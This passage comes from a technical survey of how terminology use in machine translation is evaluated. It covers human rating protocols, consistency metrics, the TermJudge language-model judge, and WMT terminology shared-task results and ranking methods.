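For each pair of systems, the researchers counted the sentences on which one beat the other and asked whether a fair coin could plausibly give so uneven a split. Five systems make ten pairs, and one pair may differ by luck, so they divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Each soft system beat each hard system on correct terms for at least two of the three evaluators, and on fluency and quality for all three. Adding constrained search to the term-trained model lowered fluency by 22 to 28 points per sentence, on what appears to be a 100-point scale. The soft systems used more correct terms than the baseline and were about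 as fluent.

Gemma and the term-trained model were too close on correct terms to tell apart. But Gemma left a term in English in 11 translations, compared with two for the term-trained model.

The question about misuse had a low kappa, but all three evaluators marked misused terms in more translations from both hard systems (32 to 55) than from either soft one (9 to 29). Kappa measures agreement on single sentences, and some of the disagreement averages out across a hundred sentences. A question too unreliable for labelling one translation can still be useful for comparing systems, provided the evaluators don't share a bias.

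### How far the Finnish result reaches

The human evaluation covered only translation from English into Finnish. Finnish nouns take many endings, which probably makes it harder to fit a forced term into a sentence. For Finnish into English, the researchers had only automatic scores, and the results were less clear. With the built-environment termbase, COMET scores were higher for plain constrained search than for the other systems that used constrained search, and higher than for back-translation without it. With the government termbase, COMET scores did not differ significantly.

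The researchers deliberately chose difficult, real termbases, and suggest that a vocabulary built for machine translation might give better results. Gemma received every synonym that the termbase listed, while each of the other systems received one at random. For "construction" in the sentence above, a system with constrained search would have had to use the term for either the built thing or the thing to be built, and neither fits.

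The researchers describe problems with the rating itself. Long legal sentences tired the evaluators. The form was so tall that they had to scroll and remember parts of the sentence. They also saw the required terms while scoring fluency, so a missing term may have lowered the fluency score, which was supposed to ignore it.

The strongest objection to the study is that its termbases may not reflect what a client needs, since some clients' terms, such as trademarks, are mandatory. The researchers wrote the set of invented brands to address this. Its English and Finnish names are unrelated, so a system can't guess one from the other, and every required term has to appear.

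Salmenkivi-Friberg and colleagues report that hard methods did badly on this set too, but the separate results for it come only from two automatic metrics, COMET and chrF2. The researchers consider COMET particularly unsuitable for arbitrary names. For example, it rated translations by EuroLLM, another prompted language model, above Gemma's, although EuroLLM used only 2 of 39 required brand names from English into Finnish and none of 26 from Finnish into English. The researchers excluded EuroLLM from the human evaluation because it left out nearly all the brand names.

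So COMET was a better guide than the term count when the glossary was noisy, but a bad guide when every term was mandatory. When every term is mandatory, the obvious first check is the term count, and a person then needs to check whether the sentence still reads well. No one has yet published that human comparison for the invented brands, so it is still unclear whether a clumsy sentence with the required trademark serves a client better than a fluent sentence without it. The answer may well depend on who will edit the text.

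### A protocol for a small evaluation

The Finnish form mixed errors in the glossary with errors in the system. To separate them in a similar check, one evaluator should go through the source sentences and remove glossary matches that do not apply, such as "fever" in "hay fever", before any of the evaluators see a translation.

For each translation, the evaluator first scores fluency and meaning without seeing the required terms, and the form locks those answers. It then shows the terms and asks for one answer about each:

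1. the required term, in the right form and place
2. the required term, in the wrong form
3. the required term, but misplaced, repeated or attached to the wrong thing
4. another translation that a specialist would accept
5. a wrong translation
6. no translation, or the term still in the source language

Each term gets exactly one answer, so nobody can mark it both correct and misused. Keeping the fourth answer separate lets the evaluator apply the client's rules afterwards. A client with a trademark counts that answer as a failure, but one who supplied a general termbase may not. Evaluators should see the surrounding sentences. Under the guidelines in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, annotators accept a translation that looks questionable alone if it is fine in the document, and reject one that looks fine alone but is wrong in context.

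At least two people should rate every item, and one of them should know the subject. Both first rate about 30 translations, discuss their differences with whoever wrote the questions, and discard those ratings. If kappa on the next batch is low, it helps to look at the disagreements before blaming the evaluators, since two of the questions may overlap. The report should give the raw agreement and the number of errors beside kappa, because kappa alone is hard to interpret when errors are rare.

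It also helps to check whether each evaluator rates consistently. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes measuring how much ratings of the same translation differ, both when one person rates it twice and when different people rate it. A few repeated items hidden in the shuffled list are enough for a rough figure of each evaluator's consistency. Short sessions should reduce the fatigue that the Finnish evaluator complained about. Including the human reference among the translations, without telling the evaluators, shows how they score a professional's work.

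The sample size depends on the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Sentences that both systems get right, or both get wrong, do not help to separate them. If System A is right and System B wrong in 15% of sentences, and the reverse holds in 5%, the difference is ten points, and about 155 sentences would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With 12.5% and 7.5%, a difference of five points, about 625 sentences would be needed. If five systems are compared and the threshold is ten times stricter, as in Finland, the figures rise to about 265 and 1,060.

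At the Finnish pace of 30 translations an hour, each evaluator needs a little over ten hours to compare two systems on 155 sentences, and more than 40 hours to detect a five-point difference. The sentences should contain as many different terms as possible. If the budget allows only 100 sentences, evaluators can still detect a method that ruins one sentence in four, but they can't rank two good systems.

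## Consistency and acceptable departures from the glossary

Term consistency is how steadily a system translates a source term the same way throughout a text. If a manual calls the same valve by two names, a technician may look for two valves, even if each name is correct alone. Evaluators who rate one term at a time may accept both names. To catch the inconsistency, an evaluator has to compare the term's occurrences with each other.

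### Scoring a system against itself

In *Automated Evaluation Metric for Terminology Consistency in MT*, Semenov and Bojar (2022) designed a consistency score for contracts. They want each source term to have one translation (consistency), different source terms to have different translations (unambiguity), and the translations to be right (adequacy). Their score does not cover adequacy, which they leave to measures such as BLEU.

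The score needs neither a human translation nor a glossary:

1. A program lists the terms in the source text. Contracts often introduce theirs with a phrase like "hereinafter referred to as", so the program can search for the phrase.
2. An alignment program finds the words that translate each term in each sentence.
3. The evaluator picks a standard translation for each term in each document, either the first one the system used or the most frequent one. Semenov and Bojar call it a pseudo-reference, because it comes from the system's own output.
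4. For each term, the evaluator calculates the share of occurrences that match the standard, then averages these shares over all terms.

Semenov and colleagues used the same procedure for WMT's 2025 terminology task, with the most frequent translation as the standard. They replaced the alignment program with the language model GPT-4o because the usual programs handled inflected words, capitals and punctuation poorly. GPT-4o tended to return too many words, such as *valor predeterminado* ("predefined value") for the Spanish translation of "predefined", so the organisers added a step that trims the surplus.

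Suppose "relief valve" occurs five times in a manual and the glossary requires *Überdruckventil* (Ü). Some systems also use *Sicherheitsventil* (S, "safety valve"), and one uses *Absperrhahn* (A, "stopcock").

| System | Five translations in order | Matches with most frequent | Matches with first | Matches with glossary | Neighbouring pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ü Ü Ü S Ü | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
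| 2 | S Ü Ü Ü Ü | 80% | 20% | 80% | 75% |
| 3 | S S S Ü Ü | 60% | 60% | 40% | 75% |
| 4 | A A A A A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

System 4 is perfectly consistent, although its translation names the wrong part for the technician to work on every time. System 2 made one early error, and scores 80% or 20% depending on which translation the evaluator takes as the standard. The last column shows a variant that Dahan and colleagues use, which checks whether each occurrence has the same translation as the one before. It ranks System 3 above System 1 because System 3 switches translation only once. *CoTERM* builds on another measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. It adds up the squared share of each translation, so Systems 1 and 2 both get 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

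A term that occurs only once always matches itself, so it scores 100% for consistency. The WMT organisers' published algorithm does not exclude such terms. In the English texts on language technology that Dahan and colleagues studied, about 40% of the concepts in a document occurred only once. If 40% of the terms score 100% for this reason and a system averages 80% on the others, its overall score is 88%.

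The score also doesn't check whether different source terms get different translations. If a manual distinguishes a relief valve from a safety valve and a system translates both as *Sicherheitsventil* throughout, each term still matches its own standard every time.

### The scores at WMT 2025

When given the real glossary, the systems at WMT 2025 all had average consistency scores between about 0.81 and 0.92. Their term accuracy varied much more. In English-to-Russian translation, CurTermNLLB used 34.6% of the required terms and o3-term-guide used 99.0%, but their consistency scores were similar, at 0.888 and 0.904.

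A system that uses nearly every required term still doesn't reach 1, probably in part because of the test data. SAP's termbase lists several translations for some source terms, and the data came from a project on ambiguous terminology, so a system that followed each sentence's glossary would sometimes have had to translate one English term in two ways. Alignment errors may also have lowered the scores.

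Semenov and colleagues also tried using the glossary's translation as the standard. Scores then fell to between 0.5 and 0.8 for systems that had received the glossary, and to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the same systems without it. They thought this version might be more informative because it separated the systems more clearly. But its Kendall's tau with term accuracy was 0.96, which means that the two scores put almost every pair of systems in the same order, so they suggest using term accuracy, which needs no alignment. The version with the most frequent translation had a tau of only 0.49 with term accuracy, so it measures something different. It is probably most useful for terms that the glossary lacks, because term accuracy can't be calculated for them.

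### Why good writers vary their terms

Every consistency score rests on the assumption that one translation per term is best, which terminology specialists have long disputed. Bowker and Hawkins (2006), in *Variation in the organization of medical terms*, describe a prescriptive school that wants terms to be fixed and later descriptive studies that found many terms have variants. Translators then have to decide which variant fits the context. *Causes of terminological variation* goes further and calls variation a natural and necessary feature of terms.

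Terms vary partly because the same thing can be classified in several ways. *Variant terminology* (Bowker, 1998) examined variants in a million words of text on optical scanners and proposed that the classification a writer has in mind influences the choice of term. A scanner can be grouped by its shape or by whether it records colour, which gives both "colour flatbed scanner" and "flatbed colour scanner".

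Other variants are acronyms, shortened forms and synonyms that avoid repetition, which French academic writing is known for. Dahan and colleagues found a sentence in which the English text has "reported speech" twice and the French has *parole rapportée* once and *discours rapporté* once. All four machine translation systems they tested used the same form both times. In another paper, "pitch" occurs 14 times. The glossary translation is *tonie*, but the French text has *hauteur* for measured values and *mélodique* in phrases such as "pitch pattern". A French reader would find this variation normal, but a glossary match counts all 14 as failures, and the switching lowers a consistency score.

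A human translation can therefore follow the glossary less often than a small model's. Dahan and colleagues compared human French translations of 32 conference papers and ten conference talks with the output of four language models. The human translations used the glossary's translation for 81.5% of term occurrences in the papers and 72.3% in the talks. Qwen3-8B, with the glossary in its prompt, reached 88.3% and 87.4%.

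These human texts are imperfect evidence of what translators do. The French papers appeared at French conferences, so researchers may have written some of them, and the makers of the corpus used machine translation to repair passages that did not line up. In the papers, the human French had more forms than the English for 34% of concepts, compared with 29% to 32% in the machine translations. In the talks, which humans translated for a translation competition, the figure was 16% for the human translations and 30% to 35% for the machine translations. So varying terms is normal in some kinds of text, but a translator who keeps to one form may be just as good.

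Matching and human judgement also differ on legal texts. Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson (2025), in *Automated Evaluation for Terminology Translation Related to the EEA Agreement*, tested 34 systems on English sentences from European regulations. Their program searched for the official Icelandic term in any inflected form. A former translator at the Icelandic government's translation centre then checked the terms in 50 sentences per system and accepted 117 translations that were not on the program's list, mostly synonyms and rephrasings. The best system scored 55.9% by matching and 79.6% by the translator's judgement. Part of the difference may arise because the program scored all 256 sentences rather than 50. Both methods ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with the same three at the top, so matching was good enough for choosing a system but not for estimating how many terms were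 wrong.

Dahan and colleagues tried to measure good variation directly. Their score, cross-term variation, measures whether a variant in the source is translated as the same kind of variant. If "automatic translation system" is translated correctly and later shortened to "translation system" in the English, the French should also shorten it, to *système de traduction*. Putting the glossary in the prompt lowered this score for all four models on the papers, from 72–74 to 67–69, and the researchers concluded that a glossary suppresses valid variation.

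The evidence for that is weak. On the talks, the score fell for two models and rose for the other two. The human French papers scored lowest, at 66.1, so the glossary moved the models closer to the human result. The score also covers only 9% of term occurrences in the papers and 3% in the talks, and it can't assess cases like "pitch", where the English term never changes.

### Judging each departure

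The same objection to counting motivates the metric in *TermJudge*, which uses a language model to judge each departure from the expected translation. The metric needs a glossary but no human translation. A program first finds every occurrence of each glossary concept in the source, including variants such as acronyms, and aligns each occurrence with its translation. The metric then scores each form of the source term separately, in five steps.

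1. **Choosing the expected translation.** If the glossary translates this form of the term, that translation is the standard. Otherwise the standard is the system's own most frequent translation, provided that the language model accepts it as correct. If not, the model writes a new one from the source text and the glossary entry.
2. **Matching.** A program compares the dictionary forms of the translation and the standard, ignoring capitals, articles, hyphens and accents. A match counts as "conforming", and the language model never sees it. Terms that occur only once skip this step, because the system's only translation would often be its own standard.
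3. **The error question.** For everything else, the model reads the sentence, the five before it, the glossary entry and the concept's earlier translations. It answers "no error" or picks one of 13 kinds of error, such as a term left in English, a paraphrase, or a literal translation that no specialist uses.
4. **The consistency question.** If the translation is correct but differs from the standard, the model decides whether the document gives a reason for the difference. Seven answers make it justified, among them a first mention, a wish to avoid repetition and a translation that the document already uses regularly. Three make it unjustified, such as switching between synonyms for no reason.
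5. **Scoring.** Conforming and justified translations cost nothing, and errors cost from 1 to 4 points. The document's score is the average penalty per occurrence, so lower is better.

If a document has 20 occurrences and a system leaves one in English (4 points) and invents a literal translation for another (3 points), the score is 7/20, or 0.35.

The English text of one research paper used "similarity", a short form not listed in the glossary, 14 times. EuroLLM-22B translated it as *similarité* 12 times and as *similitudes* twice, so *similarité* was the standard. The model that judged the translations rated *similitudes* acceptable in itself, but labelled both cases unjustified because it identified no reason for the change. One of the two sentences with *similitudes* also contained *similarité*.

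The fourth step also covers part of the ambiguity problem. If a document alternates between *percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, a kidney operation, and its acronym *PNL*, and the system writes out the full French name for both, the model can mark the lost distinction as unjustified. This applies only to forms of one concept, so the error question would have to catch two different valves with the same German name.

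### Agreement with human annotators

*TermJudge* reports two tests against human judgements. In the first, annotators had marked term errors in ten geoscience articles that one system had translated from English into French. For this test, the language model judged every term occurrence, including exact matches. The annotators had marked 1,019 of the 3,373 occurrences as errors. The model caught 61% of these and accepted 85% of the correct translations. The average of the two rates, or balanced accuracy, is 0.728, where guessing gives 0.5.

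That is useful but far from a human standard. The model flagged 215 of 227 translations that changed the content, but it accepted 40 of 65 invented literal translations. In one case it justified *friction à taux et état*, for "rate and state friction", as an established French term, although the annotators had marked it as invented. For terms that occur once, 66% of its verdicts matched the annotators', against 79% for other terms.

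Results were worst for the consistency question. Annotators had recorded 101 cases in which the translations were right but the term varied, and the model marked only four of them as unjustified. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the annotators didn't judge whether the variation was justified. This also means that the metric's main innovation, the distinction between justified and unjustified variation, has not been tested against human judgments.

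The second test used 50 biomedical documents, each in ten French versions (eight by machines and two by people). The human score for each version came from the MQM errors that annotators had marked on its terms. The main measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares how confidently the metric separates each pair of versions with how confidently the human scores do. Chance level is about 0.59.

| Method | Soft pairwise accuracy | Without terms that occur once |
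|---|---|---|
| *TermJudge* | 0.844 | 0.750 |
| GEMBA rating only the departures | 0.803 | 0.725 |
| CometKiwi rating only the departures | 0.786 | 0.752 |
| Matching with the glossary or the first translation | 0.730 | 0.778 |
| GEMBA rating whole sentences | 0.736 | 0.736 |

*TermJudge* ranks first, though its lead over the next two methods is not statistically significant. GEMBA and CometKiwi do much better when they rate only the departures than when they rate whole sentences, so a good part of the gain comes from finding the departures. When terms that occur only once are left out, no difference between *TermJudge* and the other metrics is significant, and simple matching is nominally ahead. The advantage of *TermJudge* therefore seems to come from terms that occur once, where it is least reliable but where matching often has nothing to compare with.

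The metric's lead also depends on its penalties. It deducts 1 point for omitting a term or inventing content and 4 for leaving a term in English, although the error typology behind it treats both as equally serious. The researchers recalculated the scores with thousands of other weightings. When they raised the penalty for grammar errors around a term from 1 point to 4, average agreement with the human scores fell from 0.833 to 0.774, below the best rival's 0.815, averaged the same way. A client who cares about correct endings might well prefer the heavier penalty.

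### What a glossary changes

The researchers then applied the metric to the papers and talks from the study by Dahan and colleagues. All four models had a lower average penalty with the glossary in the prompt, on both sets of texts. *TermJudge* concludes that a glossary removes real errors and not valid variation. The distribution of verdicts supports this only in part:

| Share of occurrences | Papers, no glossary | Papers, glossary | Talks, no glossary | Talks, glossary |
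|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 72.2% | 78.5% | 67.5% | 79.2% |
| Justified variation | 11.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 7.5% |
| Unjustified variation | 1.6% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Wrong term | 11.7% | 8.4% | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| Other errors | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 1.9% |

In the talks, most of the gain in conforming translations comes from fewer wrong terms. In the papers, however, conforming translations rose by 6.3 points and justified variation fell by 2.4, so more than a third of the change replaced wording that the judge considered acceptable. The average penalty doesn't reflect this loss, because neither justified nor conforming translations are penalized. A system that replaced every acceptable variant with the glossary term would score the same as one that kept them, except where it erased a distinction between two forms in the source.

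On this evidence, using the glossary was still a good choice. Wrong terms fell from 11.7% to 8.4%, which matters more to most users than losing a few synonyms, though a reader of scientific papers might care about that loss.

### Language models as judges

All these verdicts depend on one language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers chose it partly because it belongs to a different family from the systems under test, since language models tend to favour their own output. They did not check whether another model or a reworded prompt would give the same verdicts, though WMT's 2025 results show that this matters.

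For the long financial documents in that task, Semenov and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to mark errors, three sentences at a time, with the whole document and the relevant glossary entries in view. A minor error cost 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 10. These are the average penalties for four systems, each translating with and without the glossary:

| System | GPT-4o, no glossary | GPT-4o, glossary | GPT-5, no glossary | GPT-5, glossary |
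|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlendur | 74.0 | 75.7 | 33.1 | 29.2 |
| CommandAWMT | 84.8 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 37.7 |
| STITCH | 104.9 | 174.4 | 90.4 | 57.2 |
| MeGuMa | 133.1 | 166.8 | 116.0 | 85.1 |

Both judges ranked Erlendur first and CommandAWMT second. With the glossary, GPT-4o ranked MeGuMa slightly ahead of STITCH, while GPT-5 ranked STITCH well ahead. By GPT-5's count, the glossary improved all four systems, but by GPT-4o's, it made STITCH and MeGuMa much worse.

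The organisers read some of GPT-4o's output and found that it sometimes reported a terminology mismatch when the translation used the exact glossary term. Such false alarms would most affect translations that contain many glossary terms, which may explain why the glossary seemed to do harm. The organisers therefore relied more on GPT-5, but nobody had compared either judge with human evaluators on this task.

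WMT instructed its judge models to treat the glossary as a reference, not an absolute rule, and not to penalise natural alternatives. Even an accurate judge with these instructions cannot show whether a system obeyed a mandatory glossary.

False alarms become a bigger problem as systems improve. In the geoscience test, the judge flagged 983 occurrences, but the annotators considered 362 of those correct, which is 15% of all the correct translations. If a better system made term errors in only 5% of cases and the judge's rates stayed the same, then among 1,000 occurrences the judge would catch about 30 of the 50 errors and flag about 146 correct translations. Only one flag in six would be a real error. In normal use, the matching step would settle many correct translations before the judge saw them, so a larger share of the flags would be real errors. Even so, a reviewer who used the flags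 as a list of corrections would waste a lot of time.

The evaluator can check for this with little work by giving the judge a few hundred translations with known answers, including exact glossary matches, omitted terms, forbidden synonyms and terms with the wrong ending, and counting the mistakes of each kind. A program should then replace the judge for finding exact matches, as in *TermJudge*, and for finding missing terms, where the judge in the English–Finnish study was weak. Asking the judge the same questions in different words shows how stable its verdicts are.

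### When the glossary is a contract

In one of the documents scored with *TermJudge*, the glossary translation of "treatment" was *thérapeutique*, but a system wrote *traitement* throughout. The judge rated this correct and consistent with the rest of the document, so the system lost no points. For this term, term accuracy would be 0% and consistency 100%. All three results are accurate, and which one matters depends on whether the glossary was mandatory. If it was, the system failed every time, whether or not the departure was justified.

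The need for consistency is clearest in contracts. Once an agreement has defined "the Seller", a translation that later switches to a synonym may seem to introduce a third party. Semenov and Bojar, like Hauksdóttir and Steingrímsson, call inconsistent terms unacceptable in legal texts. The Icelandic evaluator still accepted many synonyms because the test asked about each term separately and did not cover consistency. A judge given one sentence at a time would also accept them.

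Some departures from the glossary are acceptable even in a contract. Semenov and Bojar give the example of an agreement that defines a "Seller" and a "Buyer" and calls them together the "contracting parties". A translator may reasonably write "contracting parties" where the source has "the Seller and the Buyer", but a consistency score would count this as two failures. The client can avoid these false failures by listing the collective term in advance as an allowed alternative.

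Many glossaries have a few mandatory trademarks and safety terms among hundreds of ordinary suggestions. The person who supplies the glossary can mark the mandatory entries. The evaluator then counts strict matches for those entries and uses a judge only for the rest. The two results are reported separately because an average would let good synonyms make up for a wrong trademark.

*TermJudge* is fairly easy to adapt to glossaries with mandatory entries. The language model only assigns labels, so changing the penalties needs no new judgements, and the program records whether each expected translation came from the glossary. An evaluator could therefore apply the full penalty to a "justified" departure from a mandatory entry. Terms that occur once need a separate check, because they skip the matching step and the metric labels any correct translation of them "conforming", even an unauthorised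 synonym. The matching step also ignores accents, so it can't distinguish *élevé* ("high") from *élève* ("pupil").

The source text also has to use terms strictly, as Dahan and colleagues point out. If an English contract alternates between "Seller" and "Vendor", a translator can't know whether they are the same party. Translating both with one word might hide a real distinction, but using two words might suggest a distinction the contract doesn't intend. Only the client can settle this, and the evaluator should leave those occurrences out of the count until they do.

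## Comparing systems on quality and on terms

A client choosing a translation system wants good translations that use the required terms, but the system with the best translations may not be the best at using the terms. WMT has run four public comparisons on this problem, in 2021, 2023, 2025 and 2026. The first, announced in WMT's *Shared Task* (2021), invited teams to use a glossary to adapt their systems to a new field. The organisers revealed some of the languages only a month before the translations were due. The later comparisons also measured how much a glossary helps.

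### Three translations of the same text

Since 2023, WMT has asked each team to translate the test texts three times: without a dictionary, with a dictionary of the proper terms, and with a dictionary of random words. One English sentence from 2025 is an instruction to open a "consumption model" containing the measures "you want to include". For this sentence, the proper dictionary had *Verbrauchsmodell* for "consumption model", and the random one had *aufnehmen* for "include" and *möchten* for "want".

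Semenov and colleagues made the random dictionaries by drawing as many words from each source sentence as the proper dictionary contained, leaving out the required terms and very common words. ChatGPT then found each word's translation in the reference, and a program checked that the translation occurred there.

The random words are needed because a glossary's translations also occur in the reference, so a system that copies them will match the reference better whether or not they are terms. For example, a German translator could use either *wollen* or *möchten* for "want", and a system without a dictionary can't know which one the reference has. The gain from no dictionary to random words therefore measures the benefit of seeing a few words of the reference, and any further gain from random words to proper terms measures the benefit of those words being terms. In all three cases the organisers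 calculate term accuracy on the proper terms.

### How much random words help

Seven teams entered 21 systems in the WMT 2023 terminology task, translating from Chinese and German into English and from English into Czech. Semenov, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) report in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Machine Translation with Terminologies* that glossaries improved the translations, but that an equal amount of other information from the reference helped about as much. They suggest that terms may matter less to the meaning of a text than people assume, or that the scores may be unable to show that terms matter more than the other information. The second explanation fits how BLEU is calculated, since a matching *möchten* raises the score as much as a matching *Verbrauchsmodell* in the same position.

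In 2025 the organisers published enough figures to separate the two gains. These are results for seven of the systems that translated software documentation from English into Spanish, German and Russian, averaged over the three languages:

| System | chrF++, no dictionary | chrF++, random words | chrF++, proper terms | Term accuracy, random words | Term accuracy, proper terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
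| o3-term-guide | 63.6 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 49.2% | 99.1% |
| DuTerm | 61.6 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 46.6% | 98.2% |
| Erlendur | 62.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 44.4% | 92.9% |
| MeGuMa | 58.9 | 64.5 | 67.2 | 46.7% | 97.4% |
| Laniqo | 55.0 | 60.2 | 61.7 | 42.7% | 99.3% |
| LC-primary | 57.5 | 61.0 | 61.4 | 38.6% | 70.2% |
| ContexTerm | 45.7 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 24.6% | 72.0% |

Random words accounted for more than half of the chrF++ gain in all seven systems. For o3-term-guide, they accounted for 4.5 of the 7.4 points. A developer who compared only the first and third columns would credit the glossary with more than twice what it contributed as a list of terms.

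Proper terms added between 2.7 and 3.7 points for the stronger systems, the first four in the table, and 0.4 and 0.3 for the last two. The weaker systems used fewer of the terms, which explains part of the difference. But Laniqo used nearly all of them and gained only 1.5 points, so the rest of its wording probably moved further from the reference as it added the terms.

The 2025 result is less discouraging for glossaries than the 2023 result, and the choice of terms may be the reason. The 2025 sentences contain only terms that an earlier system had got wrong, so a glossary could help more. In 2023 the organisers extracted the terms semi-automatically from translated texts, and systems may already have translated many of them correctly without a glossary.

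### Sentences and documents in 2025

Five systems produced at least 97% of the required terms in the sentence test, and Semenov and colleagues concluded that the test had become too easy. For the financial documents, four teams and the organisers' baseline used a glossary for the whole annual report, much of which did not apply to the chapter they were translating. CommandAWMT reached 83.6%, MeGuMa 79.5%, Erlendur 78.7% and STITCH 72.8%. The baseline, GPT-4.1-nano with the whole glossary in its prompt, fell from 90.7% on sentences to 54.7% on documents.

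The organisers counted terms differently in the two tests, and the languages and subject also changed, so length is not the only possible cause of differences between their results. CommandAWMT scored 79.9% on sentences and slightly higher on documents. MeGuMa's average combines 96.6% from English into Chinese with 62.4% from Chinese into English.

Random words helped less on documents. Erlendur's chrF++ rose by 0.5 with random words and by another 2.3 with the proper terms. MeGuMa's fell from 51.0 to 48.4 with random words but rose to 54.3 with the proper terms. MeGuMa's drop is an exception to the organisers' conclusion that any dictionary improves quality. One likely reason is that a long list of irrelevant entries interferes with translation more than one or two ordinary words do.

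### How well general scores predict term accuracy

Semenov and colleagues also compared how different scores ranked the systems in the sentence test. Kendall's tau between BLEU and chrF++ was 0.81, as expected, since both compare the output with a reference. Tau was only 0.22 between BLEU and term accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and 0.39 between chrF++ and term accuracy. If there were no ties, BLEU would put two systems in the same order as term accuracy about 61% of the time, and chrF++ about 70% of the time.

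These figures depend on which systems are compared. For the 17 systems with results in all three languages, including the baseline, tau between chrF++ and term accuracy is about 0.53, calculated from the published averages. Adding the four systems with results for only one language lowers it to about 0.37. One of these, Systran-ft, had the same scores with every dictionary, so it presumably ignored them all. Its chrF++ was 71.1, as high as the best average in the test, but its term accuracy was 44.1%. General scores are therefore a better guide to term accuracy when all the systems try to follow the glossary than when some ignore it, which is when the evaluator most needs to tell them apart.

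*North Small Translate* reports a similar pattern among large language models. Qwen 3.6 27B had the lowest quality score in the comparison, 61.9 on GEMBA, against 83.6 for North Small Translate. Their terminology scores were nearly equal, at 89.2 and 89.7.

### Pareto ranking

If quality and term accuracy rank systems differently, the organisers have to combine them. In 2023 WMT planned to take a weighted average of human ratings and term scores. In 2025 it switched to Pareto ranking, which needs no weights.

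One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Systems that no other system dominates get rank 1 and form the Pareto frontier. The organisers then remove them and repeat the procedure to find rank 2, and so on. DuTerm has lower chrF++ and lower term accuracy than o3-term-guide, so it can't be rank 1. Once the rank 1 systems are removed, it has the highest remaining score on both measures, so it is the only system at rank 2.

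Laniqo's rank shows the difficulty with this method. Laniqo shared rank 1 with o3-term-guide because its term accuracy was 0.2 points higher, although its chrF++ was 9.3 points lower. According to Liao and Melero, the test has 1,589 term occurrences, so 0.2 points is a difference of about three terms, or roughly 11 misses against 14. If the two systems were equally good with terms and missed different ones, chance would produce a gap at least that large 69% of the time. Laniqo's chrF++ with the glossary was also lower than o3-term-guide's without one.

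Laniqo also aimed at this ranking. According to Semenov and colleagues, its developers drew 100 translations of each sentence from their model and chose among them using several quality scores and a count of the terms, a method inspired by the announced evaluation. This is legitimate, and a client could do the same, but it pushes term accuracy towards 100%, where tiny differences decide which systems are on the frontier.

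A program could ignore the source text and print only the required terms for each sentence. Its term accuracy would be 100%, higher than any real system's, so it would share rank 1.

### Weighted averages and minimum scores

The table compares Pareto ranks with two alternatives. One orders systems by the plain average of the two scores, and the other orders only those that reach at least 95% on terms, by chrF++. Laniqo fares quite differently under the alternatives.

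| System | chrF++ | Term accuracy | Pareto rank | Average (place) | At least 95% on terms, then chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-term-guide | 71.0 | 99.1% | 1 | 85.1 (1st) | 1st |
| Laniqo | 61.7 | 99.3% | 1 | 80.5 (5th) | 5th |
| DuTerm | 70.1 | 98.2% | 2 | 84.2 (2nd) | 2nd |
| Erlendur | 69.3 | 92.9% | 3 | 81.1 (4th) | excluded |
| MeGuMa | 67.2 | 97.4% | 3 | 82.3 (3rd) | 3rd |
| BIT | 63.7 | 97.0% | 4 | 80.4 (6th) | 4th |

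An average of chrF++ and term accuracy is easy to understand, but its weights are arbitrary. A chrF++ of 71 does not mean that a translation is 71% good, so there is little reason to treat a point of chrF++ as equal to a point of term accuracy. In this test the weights matter little at the top of the ranking, where Laniqo would overtake o3-term-guide only if term accuracy had about 98% of the weight. They matter more lower down. With an average, a system can also make up for missing trademarks by writing fluently.

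A minimum fits the way most clients think about a contract: they decide how many missed terms they can tolerate, exclude every system that misses more, and choose the best translator from the rest. Its weakness is that a small change in the minimum can exclude a system. Erlendur would come third with a minimum of 90% but would be excluded with a minimum of 95%. A system that truly gets 95% of terms right can score anywhere from about 93.9% to 96.1% on 1,589 independent checks, so an evaluator should exclude a system only when its shortfall is larger than chance would explain. The client should also set the minimum before seeing the results, because a minimum set afterwards tends to end up just below a favourite's score.

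Pareto ranking remains useful for a public comparison, where the organisers don't know what each reader needs. It would work better if only statistically significant leads counted. o3-term-guide would then dominate Laniqo, because it is far ahead on chrF++ and not significantly behind on terms.

When a single client has some mandatory terms, it is better to set a minimum for term use and then rank the systems that meet it by quality. The ranking should preferably use human ratings, or otherwise a quality score that the terms themselves don't inflate.

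### Whether following the glossary costs quality

In 2023, Bane and colleagues found a clear trade-off between term accuracy and translation quality. Swapping glossary terms into finished translations raised the exact-match rate but lowered the COMET score. Two years later, Semenov and colleagues found little sign of this trade-off. Systems with higher term accuracy generally also had higher chrF++ scores, and only a few, including Laniqo and MeGuMa, seemed to have traded quality for term accuracy.

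Comparing systems can't show whether following a glossary more strictly makes translations better or worse. A strong language model is usually good at both translating and following instructions, so quality and term scores will rise together across systems even if each system would translate better by following the glossary less strictly. chrF++ also rewards the terms directly, since most of them are in the reference, so the gain from matching them can hide some damage elsewhere in the sentence.

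Experiments on one system at a time are more informative, but their results are mixed. In the training experiment by Liao and Melero, replacing easy examples with hard ones raised term accuracy by 11 points without lowering chrF, which went from 66.5 to 67.2. The terms may account for some of that small gain. In North Small Translate, an optional mode that takes extra steps to improve a translation raised the GEMBA score from 83.6 to 84.4 but lowered the terminology score from 89.7 to 87.9.

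*The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026) describes a translation system for Nheengatu, an Indigenous language of the Amazon. With longer training, the system's chrF++ rose but its share of correct terms fell. A larger model also had a higher chrF++ but used no more of the required terms. Writing those terms into the source text, together with extra training data, improved both measures. The developers then checked all 34 cases in which supplying a term had changed the result of the automatic term count. The term fitted the grammar of the sentence in 24 of the 26 apparent gains, and only one of the eight apparent losses was real, so the count had understated how much the glossary helped.

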